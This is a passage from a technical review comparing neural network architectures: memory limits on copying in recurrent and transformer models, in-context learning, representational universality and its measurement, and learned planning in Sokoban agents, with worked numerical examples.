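Suppose the memory has two bits, so it can be in four states. There are eight strings of three binary symbols. After reading one, the model writes its output from the memory alone, so two strings that lead to the same state get the same output. At most four of the eight outputs can be right. In general, with an alphabet of D symbols there are D^L strings of length L, and a memory with |S| possible states can reproduce at most |S| of them. For random strings, the probability of an error is therefore at least

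1 − |S| / D^L.

If the memory has fewer than L log₂ D − 1 bits, the model fails on more than half of all strings of length L from an alphabet of D letters. A random letter from an alphabet of 26 carries about 4.7 bits, so a memory of 1,000 bits can reliably hold about 210 letters. Training doesn't change this limit, and adding weights raises it only if they enlarge the memory.

In practice, recurrent models have much larger memories. Jelassi and colleagues calculate that 1,000 32-bit numbers can store at least 2,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000. Ordinary text is also more compressible than random symbols. The counting argument therefore does not rule out perfect copying by a recurrent model over moderate lengths, but it does not show whether the model will learn to do it.

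A transformer can copy a text without compressing it. It finds where its last n output tokens occur in the original and outputs the token that follows them there. In "the red fox saw the blue fox", "the" can be followed by "red" or "blue", but "saw the" is followed only by "blue". Jelassi and colleagues prove that a transformer with two layers can use this method. It fails only if the text contains the same n tokens twice. For a random string of L tokens drawn from an alphabet of D, the probability of such a repeat is below L²/Dⁿ. With 300 letters, an alphabet of 26 and n = 5, it is less than 1 per cent.

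The drawback is that memory grows with the text. For copying random strings, this growth is close to the minimum possible because, by the counting argument, any model's memory must grow in proportion to the string's length.

### Learning to copy

Jelassi and colleagues trained transformers and Mamba models, each with about 160 million weights, on random strings of letters. Their LSTM had only about 40 million weights because larger ones were hard to train. They tested the models on strings of up to 300 letters from the same distribution as the training strings. The transformers needed about a hundredth as many training examples as Mamba, and the LSTM did not learn the task at all.

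They then trained the models on strings of up to 50 tokens until all copied them perfectly, and tested them on strings of up to 1,000. Mamba and the LSTM failed almost as soon as the strings exceeded the training lengths. The transformers declined more gradually, at a rate that depended on how they encoded positions. Rotary encoding, which Llama 2 uses, did much worse than either an encoding that favours nearby tokens or no position encoding at all. An encoding that restricts some attention heads to the last few tokens and leaves others unrestricted made copying almost perfect up to 1,000 tokens. So the choice of position encoding within the transformer also had a large effect on out-of-distribution behaviour.

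In a further test, the best of these transformers copied strings in which a sequence of n tokens occurred twice. Its accuracy stayed about the same for repeats of up to four tokens and fell for repeats of five or more. The model seems to track its position in the string by matching about five tokens, much as in the proof.

Jelassi and colleagues also separated memory from other possible causes of the recurrent models' failures. In one task, the model read a long string and then a short key from it, and had to output what followed the key in the string. After training on strings of up to 30 tokens, Mamba and the LSTM did poorly on longer ones, whereas transformers lost little accuracy up to 100 tokens. When the key came before the string, the recurrent models were perfect at every length tested and beat some of the transformers. They could keep the key in memory until it appeared in the string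 and discard everything else. Both tasks use the same strings and keys, so the large change in the results comes from how much the model has to remember.

### Equal loss with unequal recall

The same weakness appears in models trained on ordinary text. Jelassi and colleagues compared Mamba with Pythia, a family of transformers, at sizes from about 410 million to 2.8 billion weights. Both were trained on the Pile, a large collection of English text and code, and used the same tokens. Mamba generally had slightly lower perplexity than Pythia at the same size.

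The smallest Pythia model copied passages of natural text far better than the largest Mamba model, even though Mamba's memory could in principle have held them. Shuffling the words, which makes a text harder to compress, reduced the accuracy of both models but hurt Mamba more. The largest Mamba scored zero on shuffled passages of length 300.

In a more practical test, the prompt contained an invented phone book and the model had to give one person's number. With 70 or more entries in the book, the Pythia model with 410 million weights beat the Mamba model with 2.8 billion. On SQuAD, the largest models of both families performed about equally well on short paragraphs, but Mamba's answers got worse more quickly as the paragraphs grew longer.

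Different teams trained Pythia and Mamba, so their training methods may account for some of the difference. But the smaller copying experiments, in which one team trained both architectures, showed a difference in the same direction.

A calculation shows how perplexity can miss so large a gap. Suppose that one token in 200 requires exact recall of something far back, and that a model without this ability incurs two extra nats of loss on each such token. Its average loss rises by 0.01 nats. Kaplan and colleagues put the variation between seeds at about 0.02, so this increase could easily be due to chance. A small advantage on the other tokens would more than offset the increase.

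Kaplan and colleagues could predict transformers' performance on other kinds of text almost entirely from their loss. Models from different families can have the same loss but behave very differently, as we would expect from Skalse's claim. Recurrent networks can also outperform transformers, as they often did in state tracking.

### Learning from examples in the prompt

In-context learning means picking up a task from examples in the prompt without any change to the weights. The model must find relevant examples earlier in its input, so one might expect in-context learning to depend on attention.

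Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022), in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, tested this with handwritten characters. Each training sequence had eight labelled characters, followed by a ninth for the model to label. In "bursty" sequences, three of the eight belonged to the same class as the ninth. Each class kept the same label throughout training, so the model could either memorise the labels or read the answer from the sequence. To see which it did, Chan and colleagues showed it two new classes of character, randomly labelled 0 and 1. The model could do better than chance on these only by using the labels in the sequence.

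A transformer succeeded after training on 1,600 classes with 90 per cent bursty sequences. An LSTM and a simpler recurrent network, with the same depth, layer size and number of weights, never did better than chance in an extensive search over training settings. They were also worse at the memorised labels, so a stronger preference for memorising does not explain their failure. Transformers also failed when the sequences weren't bursty or there were too few classes, so the architecture was not enough by itself.

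*Is attention required for ICL?* (Lee, Jiang and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2023) repeated this experiment with thirteen architectures. In-context learning appeared in the best runs of every architecture except one type of CNN. The three recurrent networks succeeded in their best runs but still failed on average, and Lee and colleagues attribute the successes to lucky settings in a large search. Chan and colleagues' result therefore shows that training rarely leads recurrent networks to in-context learning when memorising also works, not that they are incapable of it.

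Attention alone did not determine which architectures tended to use the context. When half the sequences were bursty, the transformer based on Llama 2 tended strongly to use the context, and so did Hyena, which replaces attention with long convolutions and gates. The transformer based on GPT-2 showed this tendency only when the share of bursty sequences was higher. Lee and colleagues suspect that the way Llama 2 encodes positions explains the difference. RetNet, which uses a recurrent mechanism related to attention, learned in context in only 2 of 108 runs, even though it had been among the best on tasks that could be solved only by using the context.

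In that earlier set of tasks, Lee and colleagues gave the networks new problems in every prompt, so they could not memorise the answers. One task was to predict y for a new x after seeing pairs (x, y) from an unknown linear function. All thirteen architectures could learn the easy versions. On the hardest version of this task, Mamba, RetNet and both transformers matched ridge regression, a standard statistical method, after 31 examples, the most they had seen in training. With more examples, their performance quickly deteriorated. The LSTM did worse at prompt lengths seen in training but was competitive at longer ones.

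They also trained language models with about 33 million weights on simple children's stories. An LSTM and a CNN reached similar average losses, but differed considerably in how much their predictions improved between early and late tokens. Again, models with similar average losses used their context differently.

It is less clear whether models of this size learn new tasks from natural language. Lee and colleagues gave them pairs of sentences, such as one saying that a girl hurt her knee and another saying that she was sad, and asked them to fill in "happy" or "sad" in a final pair. Accuracy soon levelled off, and the researchers think the models mainly learned which words were possible answers. When the researchers swapped the two words throughout the prompts, only Hyena improved steadily with more examples.

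According to Jelassi and colleagues, a 2024 study by Akyürek and others found that transformers have an advantage in learning an artificial language from examples in the prompt, because their attention heads match short sequences of tokens. This fits the copying experiments. Attention has an advantage when a model must retrieve a particular item from the prompt, but a compact summary can be enough to estimate a linear function or a class average.

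### Combining attention and recurrence

Jelassi and colleagues recommend hybrid models, which add an attention-like mechanism to a state-space model. They compare such a model to a human translator, who can memorise only a short sequence but can translate a novel by looking back at the text.

The counting argument does not apply to a model if any layer keeps the keys and values of all earlier tokens. If 4 of 32 layers use attention and the rest are recurrent, the model stores one eighth as many keys and values as a transformer with layers of the same size. It can still look back at every token, though it must learn to do so in training. Such hybrids therefore offer a direct test of why models with equal loss differ in recall. If replacing a few recurrent layers with attention restores accurate copying but hardly changes the loss, then the original model copied poorly because it could not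 look back at earlier tokens, and the loss was insensitive to this.

A model that combines recurrence with attention may keep the inductive bias of its recurrent part. Adding attention to Kharitonov and Chaabouni's LSTMs hardly changed their tendency to count. The task was small and artificial, but the result suggests that two models could be equally good at recall and still generalise differently.

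Combining two mechanisms does not guarantee an advantage. In Tay and colleagues' study, the Evolved Transformer, which mixes attention with convolutions, had a slightly lower loss than the standard transformer at the smallest size (2.45 against 2.47) but a higher loss at the largest (1.55 against 1.49).

Comparing architectures requires models whose designs are public, such as Pythia, Mamba, Llama 2 and xLSTM. Developers do not publish the full architectures of many leading commercial models, so outsiders often cannot tell whether such a model is a pure transformer or a hybrid, or attribute its behaviour to either design.

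## Whether features and algorithms inside networks agree

Pythia and Mamba predict ordinary text about equally well but differ in how well they copy from it. These results don't show how much the two have in common internally. That question matters in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out from a network's weights and internal activity how it computes its outputs. Most of this research on language models concerns transformers, and its findings will carry over to other architectures only if those work similarly.

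Universality here means that different networks learn similar features and circuits when they train on similar tasks. A feature is a property of the input that a network represents internally, such as a curved edge in a picture. A circuit is a set of connected parts that computes something from features. In *Convergent Learning* (2015), Li, Yosinski and colleagues looked for matching neurons in separately trained networks. In *Zoom In* (2020), Olah and colleagues reported that the early layers of many image networks contain curve detectors and that analogous circuits implement them.

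*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) distinguishes a strong and a weak form of the universality hypothesis. The strong form is that the same features and circuits arise in all models trained in similar ways, while the weak form is that the models share underlying principles but each implements them in somewhat arbitrary features and circuits. If the strong form is true, a researcher who fully understands one network understands the others too, but if only the weak form is true, the researcher still has to find out which of the possible solutions each network uses.

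### How to compare two representations

The third neuron in one network has no reason to do the same job as the third neuron in another, so most measures compare relations between inputs instead. One of them, mutual nearest-neighbour overlap, asks whether two networks place the same inputs close together. For n inputs, it is

s = (1/nk) Σᵢ |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)|,

where N_A(i) contains the k inputs that network A places closest to input i, and the bars count the inputs that appear in both sets. A score of 1 means that every input has the same neighbours in both networks.

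Another common measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares the whole pattern of similarities between inputs, so large distances count as well as small ones. If each network represents an input by a single number, linear CKA is the squared correlation between the two lists of numbers. The table applies both measures to three toy networks of this kind, with k = 1.

| Network | Cat | Dog | Car | Lorry | Neighbour overlap with A | CKA with A |
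|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 4 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 0.5 | 0.92 |
| C | 4 | 0 | 13 | 9 | 1 | 0.54 |

B has nearly the same layout as A, but the dog's nearest neighbour is now the car. C has a different layout, but every item has the same nearest neighbour as in A. Which network is more similar to A therefore depends on whether we compare layouts or nearest neighbours.

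Model stitching tests similarity more directly. A researcher feeds the output of one network's early layers into another network's later layers, with only a simple learned conversion in between. If the combined network performs well, the later layers can use the other network's representation. Lenc and Vedaldi found in 2015 that the early layers of CNNs are more interchangeable in this way than the later ones.

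### The Platonic representation hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that the representations in networks with different architectures, objectives and kinds of data are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which people see only shadows of the real world. In this analogy, images and text are the shadows, and a capable enough network trained on either recovers the reality behind them.

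"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" compared 78 vision models by measuring how often two models placed the same images near each other. Models that did well on many tasks had similar representations, while weak models differed more from each other. The paper also compared vision models with language models by giving the vision models pictures from Wikipedia and the language models the captions, then checking whether pictures that were neighbours in one model had captions that were neighbours in the other. Language models that predicted text better agreed more with the vision models.

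Huh and colleagues suggest that networks learn similar representations partly because fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so training on more tasks leaves fewer options. They also suggest that a larger network is more likely to be able to express the best representation, whatever its architecture, whereas two small networks may settle on different approximations. If they are right, architecture should matter less as networks grow.

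### What remains after calibration

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) object in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that larger networks can score higher even when their representations have nothing in common. With a fixed number of inputs, the CKA between two unrelated representations rises as they get wider. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. There are 144 pairs of layers to compare between two 12-layer models and 1,024 between two 32-layer models, so the deeper models have more chances of a high score.

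To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the inputs of one model, so that each picture is paired with a random caption, and repeat the whole procedure many times, including the search for the best layers. This gives a threshold τ that chance alone rarely exceeds. For measures with a maximum of 1, the calibrated score is

s_cal = max((s − τ)/(1 − τ), 0).

Suppose a small model scores 0.40 with a threshold of 0.25, and a large one scores 0.50 with a threshold of 0.40. The calibrated scores are 0.20 and 0.17, so they fall slightly with size instead of rising.

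They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models and 1,024 captioned pictures. Calibration lowered the correlation between linear CKA and the language models' ability from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85, because the chance level of this measure depends on the number of neighbours and inputs, not on the network's width. They conclude that networks converge on which inputs are neighbours but not on the distances between them, and call this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis.

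Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, reply that the calibration can remove a real trend, because the layer with the highest chance level sets the threshold even if the best match is in other layers. They measured the rank correlation between CKA and model size in four families of language models.

| Family | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
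| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

The calibrated trend kept its sign in all four families when Shi and colleagues chose the middle or last layer in advance. So convergence in the overall layout is still possible. But the evidence on both sides is fragile, because LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA had only three sizes each, and normalising the activations differently turned the BLOOMZ trends at the middle layer strongly negative for both neighbour overlap and CKA.

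The neighbour overlap that survives calibration is also coarse. Vision and language models agree on broad categories but arrange the details differently. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) increased the number of pictures and captions from 1,024 to 15 million, and the overlap between a vision model's ten nearest neighbours and a language model's fell from 13.5 to 0.8 per cent. In a small collection, the nearest thing to a photograph of a car may be the only other car. In a large one, the vision model finds a car in the same pose, while the language model finds a caption about the same make. When Koepke and colleagues instead set the number of neighbours to 1 per cent of the collection's size, the overlap stayed stable as the collection grew.

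Pairs of models that process the same kind of data kept an overlap of 35 to 62 per cent in the large collections. When Shi and colleagues enlarged a set of pictures 64-fold, the overlap for ten nearest neighbours fell by about 90 per cent between vision and language models and by about 60 per cent between different vision models, based on the median slopes. It hardly changed between Pythia models trained from different seeds. Pythia models are language models, so they are an imperfect baseline for vision models, but the result suggests that two different vision models agree much less on fine detail than two runs of the same model do.

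This dispute is mainly about images and text. It provides little direct evidence about architecture, because all the language models in it are transformers, and so are the vision models that Gröger and Shi and their colleagues used. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) adds the philosophical objection that measured alignment may partly reflect spurious correlations and so does not establish that networks represent a single underlying reality.

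### Why flexible networks might agree

In van Rossem and Saxe's theory, a flexible network's architecture affects only how fast each part of it learns, which is a reason to expect different architectures to agree.

A simplified version of the argument needs only two numbers. Suppose that two similar training examples lie a distance g apart in the hidden layer, and that the later layers multiply this gap by w. The outputs then differ by wg, while the correct outputs differ by t. Under gradient descent on the squared error, g changes at the rate a·w(t − wg) and w at the rate b·g(t − wg), where a and b are the learning speeds of the earlier and later layers. Throughout training, w²/b − g²/a stays constant. If both numbers start close to zero, training therefore ends with

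g² = t·√(a/b).

When earlier and later layers learn at the same speed, pairs of inputs whose correct outputs differ by 1, 4 and 9 end up 1, 2 and 3 apart in the hidden layer. In an architecture whose earlier layers learn 16 times as fast as its later ones, they end up 2, 4 and 6 apart. The architecture changes the scale of these distances but not their ratios, which come from the data.

The argument fails if the starting weights are large. With equal speeds, a t of 4, and starting values of 3 for w and 0.5 for g, the gap ends at about 1.25 instead of 2, because the network can fit the data without moving its representation far. Van Rossem and Saxe also limit their theory to large, complex networks whose design does not strongly constrain the hidden representation. This excludes convolutional networks that have no information about position and recurrent networks whose memory is too small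 for their input. The argument also does not determine how a network represents inputs unlike the training data, since no error signal moves those representations to a particular place.

The training method can also determine whether representations agree. Shi and colleagues trained linear autoencoders, networks that compress an input and then reconstruct it. With plain gradient descent, none of 48 pairs of runs met the study's standards for agreement on neighbours, distances or CKA, however many training examples were used. With weight decay, which penalises large weights, the runs agreed reliably from about 4,000 examples on. This fits Braun and colleagues' result that the data determine the representation when the weights are as small as possible. However, *Neural Thermodynamics* (2025) gives a theorem in which independently trained networks reach perfectly aligned representations and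 weight decay destroys the alignment. The results are compatible because they rest on different assumptions, but they show that weight decay does not affect agreement in the same way in all networks.

### One family of algorithms, many choices

To compare algorithms, researchers need tasks they can understand completely. Chughtai and colleagues trained small networks on groups, the kind of structure that describes state tracking. Given two elements of a group, a and b, the network has to output the element that results from combining them.

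Addition modulo 12, as on a clock face, is an easy case. Each number n corresponds to a rotation of 30n degrees. To add 9 and 5, the network rotates by 270 degrees and then by 150. The total is 420 degrees, which is equivalent to 60 degrees, the position of 2. The network then scores each candidate answer c as 2·cos(θ), where θ is the angle between the combined rotation and the position of c. The correct answer gets a score of 2, but the neighbouring 3 scores only slightly lower, at 1.73.

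A second circuit can do the same with every angle multiplied by 5. The correct answer again scores 2, but the candidate 3 is now 150 degrees away and scores −1.73. The two circuits' scores add up to 4 for the correct answer and 0 for 3. Several multiples work, and a network can use any combination of them.

Other groups need larger matrices in place of rotations. Mathematicians call such an assignment of matrices to group elements a representation of the group, a different sense of the word from the one used so far. The network looks up a matrix for each input and multiplies the two. To score each candidate answer c, it multiplies the result by the matrix for c's inverse and adds up the diagonal entries. This sum is largest when c is the right answer. The group of 120 permutations of five objects has six basic representations besides the trivial one. The simplest assigns 1 to permutations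 that take an even number of swaps and −1 to those that take an odd number.

In the network that Chughtai and colleagues examined most closely, this sign and a four-dimensional representation explained 85 per cent of the variation in the scores. Removing the other 15 per cent did not make the network worse. Of its 128 hidden neurons, 7 dealt with the sign, 119 with the four-dimensional representation, and 2 were always off. Deleting the product of the four-dimensional matrices from the hidden layer raised the loss from almost zero to 7.55, which is worse than guessing.

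They then repeated the analysis for seven groups, with both fully connected networks and transformers. All the networks used this method, which supports weak universality. But when they trained one fully connected network on the permutations from 50 random seeds, the runs learned different representations and different numbers of them, so circuits could differ even within one architecture. The selection was random but far from uniform, since most runs learned the sign and the four-dimensional representation and none learned the six-dimensional one. Transformers consistently used fewer representations than fully connected networks, despite having more weights. Architecture thus affected which solutions in a shared family were likely.

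How the mechanism works is not settled. *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander et al., 2023) describes similar networks trained on permutations in terms of subgroups instead.

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found that networks use the circle in different ways even for addition on a clock face. Some add the angles as described above, while others take the midpoint between the two numbers on the circle. The midpoint of 9 and 5 lies in the direction of 210 degrees. Doubling this angle gives 420 degrees, which again points to 2. But this midpoint is only half as far from the centre as the numbers are, and for opposite numbers, such as 9 and 3, the midpoint is the centre itself and has no direction. A network that uses midpoints therefore needs other circuits, with other multiples of the angle, to handle such pairs.

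Networks with ordinary attention tended to add the angles, and networks with attention fixed at equal weights tended to use midpoints. The change in architecture led to a different algorithm that gave the same answers. McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that both algorithms are versions of a single, more abstract procedure, which combines approximate answers from several circuits. Whether two networks use the same algorithm depends on how detailed the description of the algorithm is, much as the similarity of two representations depends on the measure used.

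### Recurrent networks with the same dynamics

A recurrent network's state changes with every input, and its algorithm is the pattern of those changes. In *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks*, Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) studied thousands of trained recurrent networks, including LSTMs, GRUs and simpler designs. They looked for fixed points, which are states the network stays in if it receives no new input.

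One task was to remember the latest value of three separate bits. Three bits have eight possible combinations, so a network that solves the task needs eight stable states and a way to move between them when a bit changes. The geometry of these states, meaning their distances and angles, depended strongly on the architecture, but the number of fixed points and the transitions between them were often the same in all architectures.

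These networks solved the task in the same way, but they would have differed on a measure based on geometry. The task itself calls for eight stable states, which makes the similarity less surprising. Shared structure would be more informative on a task that could be solved with several kinds of dynamics.

### Features in Pythia and Mamba

In *Towards Universality*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024) made the most direct comparison of features in a transformer and a state-space model. The transformer was Pythia, with 160 million weights, and the state-space model was Mamba, with 130 million, both trained on the same text.

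Individual neurons are a poor unit for such a comparison, because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Wang and colleagues therefore used sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a model's internal vector x as a sum of a few items from a long list of directions:

x ≈ Σᵢ fᵢ(x)·dᵢ.

Each direction dᵢ is one feature, and fᵢ(x) is its strength, which is zero for most features at any one token. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises large total strength. Each of Pythia's 12 layers and Mamba's 24 had its own autoencoder. The internal vector had 768 numbers in both models, and each autoencoder had 24,576 features.

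Researchers ran Pythia and Mamba on a million tokens of web text and recorded how strongly each feature responded to each token. For each Pythia feature, they found the Mamba feature whose responses correlated most closely with its own. The average of these best correlations was 0.74, and more than 30 per cent of the Pythia features had a match above 0.95. The same procedure found almost no similarity between individual neurons.

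The 0.74 figure is hard to interpret by itself. It might mean that the architectures differ in a quarter of what they learn, or that the method never gives a much higher value. Wang and colleagues therefore added two comparisons in which the architecture stays the same.

| What differs | Average best correlation |
|---|---|
| Only the training of the autoencoders | 0.81 |
| The model's seed as well | 0.76 |
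| The architecture as well (Pythia and Mamba) | 0.74 |

Two sets of features extracted from the same model fall 0.19 short of a perfect match. Training the model from a new seed adds 0.05 to the shortfall, and switching from Pythia, a transformer, to Mamba adds only another 0.02. Without the comparison between seeds, a reader could mistake the whole shortfall of 0.26 for an effect of architecture. For over 60 per cent of Pythia's features, the match in Mamba was about as good as the match in the second Pythia model. Matching features usually sit at about the same relative depth, so a feature's layer number in Mamba, which has twice as many layers, is about double its layer number in Pythia.

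The comparison slightly favours Mamba, because each Pythia feature has about 590,000 candidate matches in Mamba but only 295,000 in the second Pythia model. The best of many candidates tends to score higher than the best of fewer. Gröger and colleagues found the same selection effect in searches over layers. The true drop in score from changing the architecture may therefore be somewhat more than 0.02.

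Simple features also tended to match better than complex ones, a difference hidden in the averages. Wang and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o rate each feature's complexity from examples of text that activated it. The best-matched features were mostly simple ones that respond to a single token, such as a punctuation mark or a prefix. A feature for the semicolon has to be active at every semicolon and nowhere else, so any two such features correlate almost perfectly. Features for the same broad theme can respond more strongly to different passages in Pythia and Mamba, and their correlation is typically between 0.3 and 0.8. Features with correlations below about 0.2 mostly had no recognisable meaning.

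Complexity also lowers the match between seeds, so subtracting one score from the other removes most of its effect. But the data also constrain simple features the most. An untrained network already gives each token its own input vector, so a good match on semicolons is weak evidence of what the two models learned. If Pythia and Mamba differ in how they handle long passages, the difference is more likely to appear in complex features, and a high average can hide it. Sparse autoencoders may also miss some of a model's features, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that rare features they failed to capture may behave differently in the two architectures.

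### The induction circuit

The same study compared one circuit. If a text contains "Marie Curie" and later "Marie" again, a language model can predict "Curie" by looking up what followed the first "Marie". Transformers do this with two attention heads. The first adds information about the previous token to each token's representation, so the representation of "Curie" records that it follows "Marie". At the second "Marie", the other head uses this information to find "Curie".

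To find the equivalent in Mamba, Wang and colleagues replaced parts of its internal activity with values from its processing of a slightly altered text, such as one with a different surname, and measured how much the prediction changed. The state in layer 17 mattered most. Before this layer updates its state, a short convolution mixes each token with the few before it, which joins "Marie" to "Curie". The state stores the pair, and the model retrieves it when "Marie" appears again. Mamba follows the same two steps without attention heads.

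The one difference was that Mamba writes the pair into its state one token after "Curie", although nothing in its design requires the delay. Wang and colleagues saw early signs of the same delay in another task and do not know what causes it. Their comparison of circuits was qualitative, unlike the comparison of features.

More recent comparisons partly disagree. *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* (Nagaraj, 2026) used 10 million tokens to compare the features of Mamba (130 million weights) and Pythia (70 million weights), and found no systematic divergence. But Pythia had separate features for different formatting oddities, whereas Mamba combined unrelated oddities in the same feature. Nagaraj attributes this to Mamba's limited state, although the models also differed in size.

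*Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (2026) reports an activation similarity of 0.78 between Mamba and transformer circuits but a functional similarity of only 0.23. It also reports that 5 per cent of features were transferable from one architecture to the other. If features can respond to the same inputs and still serve different functions, correlations such as those of Wang and colleagues overstate the agreement. The 5 per cent figure would count against universality only if features transferred much better between two networks of the same architecture trained from different seeds.

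### From shared internals to shared behaviour

As the toy networks that add two numbers showed, similar representations do not guarantee similar outputs. Koepke and colleagues point to other studies in which models worked compatibly even though their internal representations did not align.

A full description of an algorithm can let us predict more. If a network adds numbers by finding midpoints on a circle, we can expect it to be least confident about numbers opposite each other on the circle, and we can check this without training another network. We can make such predictions because researchers have accounted for nearly everything these small networks do, whereas they have described only a few circuits in language models.

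A shared circuit may not be enough to predict how well a model performs. Pythia and Mamba models can both look up what followed an earlier token, yet Mamba did much worse in the copying tests of Jelassi and colleagues. The two can run the same procedure with the same result on a short text, but on a long one Mamba's fixed-size state may no longer hold the token pair it needs. The circuit diagram is the same in both cases, so predicting the failure also requires knowing the architecture.

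Two networks can contain the same circuits but differ in which one determines the output. In the transformer that Ahuja and colleagues studied, one set of attention heads formed questions by the hierarchical rule and another by the linear rule. If two networks contained both sets, but the first was stronger in one network and the second in the other, they would form different questions from "My dogs that don't bark do run". A comparison that matches each feature with its closest counterpart could still rate the networks as almost identical, because correlation ignores how strongly a feature affects the output. To test whether internal similarity predicts whether networks follow the same rule, researchers would have to compare many pairs, including pairs that differ only in their seeds, and check whether those with the most similar features and circuits also agree most often on sentences that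 the training data left ambiguous.

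## Architecture and learned planning

Planning is one ingredient of the goal-directed behaviour that Skalse thought might depend on architecture, and researchers can look for it inside a network. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) count an agent as planning if it forms sequences of possible future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets the result influence what it does. A network therefore needs somewhere to represent future actions or states, a way to evaluate them, and enough successive computation steps to revise a choice.

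If a box has to travel 18 squares to its target and each layer of a network can extend a partial route by one square, building the route from the box alone takes 18 layers, while building it from both ends takes nine. The network's depth fixes how many of these steps it can take in one pass. Recurrent networks and looped transformers can take more by running the same layers again, and a recurrent network's memory can carry an unfinished plan over to the next move. Attention can pass information between any two squares in a single layer, but a choice that depends on the outcome of another choice still needs a later layer. With any of these architectures, the network still has to learn how to evaluate plans.

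### A recurrent network that plays Sokoban

In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes around a walled grid onto target squares. The player can't pull, so one push into a corner can make the puzzle unsolvable. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained networks on puzzles with four boxes on a 10 by 10 grid. They used model-free reinforcement learning, which adjusts the weights to increase reward without giving the agent a simulator of the game or a search procedure.

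Their network, the DRC (deep repeated ConvLSTM), is built from LSTMs whose memory is a grid of positions and whose updates are convolutions. The version called DRC(3,3) stacks three of these modules and runs the stack three times before every move. If f is one pass through the stack, i the encoded picture of the board and s the memory left from the previous move, the new memory is

s′ = f(f(f(s, i), i), i).

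The table gives the percentage of new levels that each network solved after 20 million and 1 billion moves of training.

| Network | Design | 20 million | 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRC(3,3) | recurrent, with a grid memory | 80 | 99 |
| ResNet | deep CNN with residual connections | 14 | 96 |
| CNN | plain CNN | 25 | 92 |
| I2A | simulates futures with a learned model | 21 | 84 |
| LSTM(3,3) | recurrent, without a grid | 5 | 74 |
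| ATreeC | shaped like a search tree | 1 | 57 |
| VIN | shaped like a classical planning algorithm | 12 | 56 |

Recurrence alone doesn't explain the DRC's success, because the LSTM without a grid did worse than both feed-forward CNNs. Building in the structure of a planning algorithm didn't help either, since I2A, ATreeC and VIN all did worse than the plain CNN.

All the networks learned from the same levels with the same reinforcement learning algorithm, but Guez and colleagues tuned the general training settings on the DRC. They did try several ResNet designs and many settings for VIN and ATreeC, but they did not match the networks' sizes or the amount of arithmetic per move. Replacing the DRC with a ResNet also removes two things at once, the repeated passes and the memory between moves.

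Other versions of the DRC partly separate memory between moves from repetition within a move. DRC(9,1) runs nine different modules once each per move, so it keeps its memory between moves but repeats nothing within a move. It learned more slowly than DRC(3,3) at first but did about as well in the end, and on harder levels it overtook DRC(3,3), by 94 to 91.5 per cent. Repeating the same layers within a move is therefore not essential. DRC(1,9), which runs a single module nine times per move, was less effective, perhaps because it has far fewer weights.

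Guez and colleagues judged planning by behaviour, expecting a planner to learn from few examples, cope with unfamiliar puzzles and benefit from extra time. With only 10,000 training levels, DRC(3,3)'s solve rate was 6.5 percentage points lower on new levels than on training levels, compared with 33.5 points lower for the smaller DRC(1,1). On levels with seven boxes instead of four, the larger network's solve rate fell by 3.5 per cent and the smaller one's by 18.5 per cent. Both tests compare sizes of one architecture, so they provide little evidence about the effect of recurrence itself.

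Guez and colleagues compared how architectures use extra computing time by making trained agents stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level while the network kept computing. With the extra time, DRC networks solved about 5 per cent more medium-difficulty levels. An LSTM without a grid did not improve, because it had not learned to use the extra time.

### Reading and changing a plan

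An agent might pass such tests with many good rules of thumb. Bush and colleagues therefore searched the memory of a DRC(3,3) for plans using linear probes. These are simple classifiers that predict a fact from a network's internal activity. At each square of the board, a layer's memory holds a vector g of 32 numbers. The probe computes a score w_k·g for each answer k (up, down, left, right or never) and picks the highest. One probe predicted which way the agent would next push a box off the square, and another predicted from which direction the agent would next enter it. Both did far better than probes applied to the board itself.

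The pushes predicted for the whole board mostly formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and in some levels a longer route that worked replaced an impossible one. When Bush and colleagues held the agent still for five steps, the routes predicted its later moves more accurately.

A probe can also find information that the network never uses, so the researchers tried to change the plan. They designed levels with a short and a long route and added probe vectors w_k to the memory g. They added the vector for "never" along the short route and the vector for the correct direction at the start of the long one. Depending on the layer, the agent took the long route in 90 to 99 per cent of trials and pushed a box along it in 56 to 81 per cent. With random vectors of similar size, the interventions succeeded in 4 to 34 per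 cent.

These levels were simple and hand-made. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, made similar changes in difficult standard levels. Given a probe vector p and a target score α, they changed the activity h only as much as necessary:

h′ = h + p · max(0, α − p·h) / ‖p‖².

With p = (2, 0), h = (1, 3) and α = 10, the score starts at 2. The new activity is (5, 3), which gives a score of 10.

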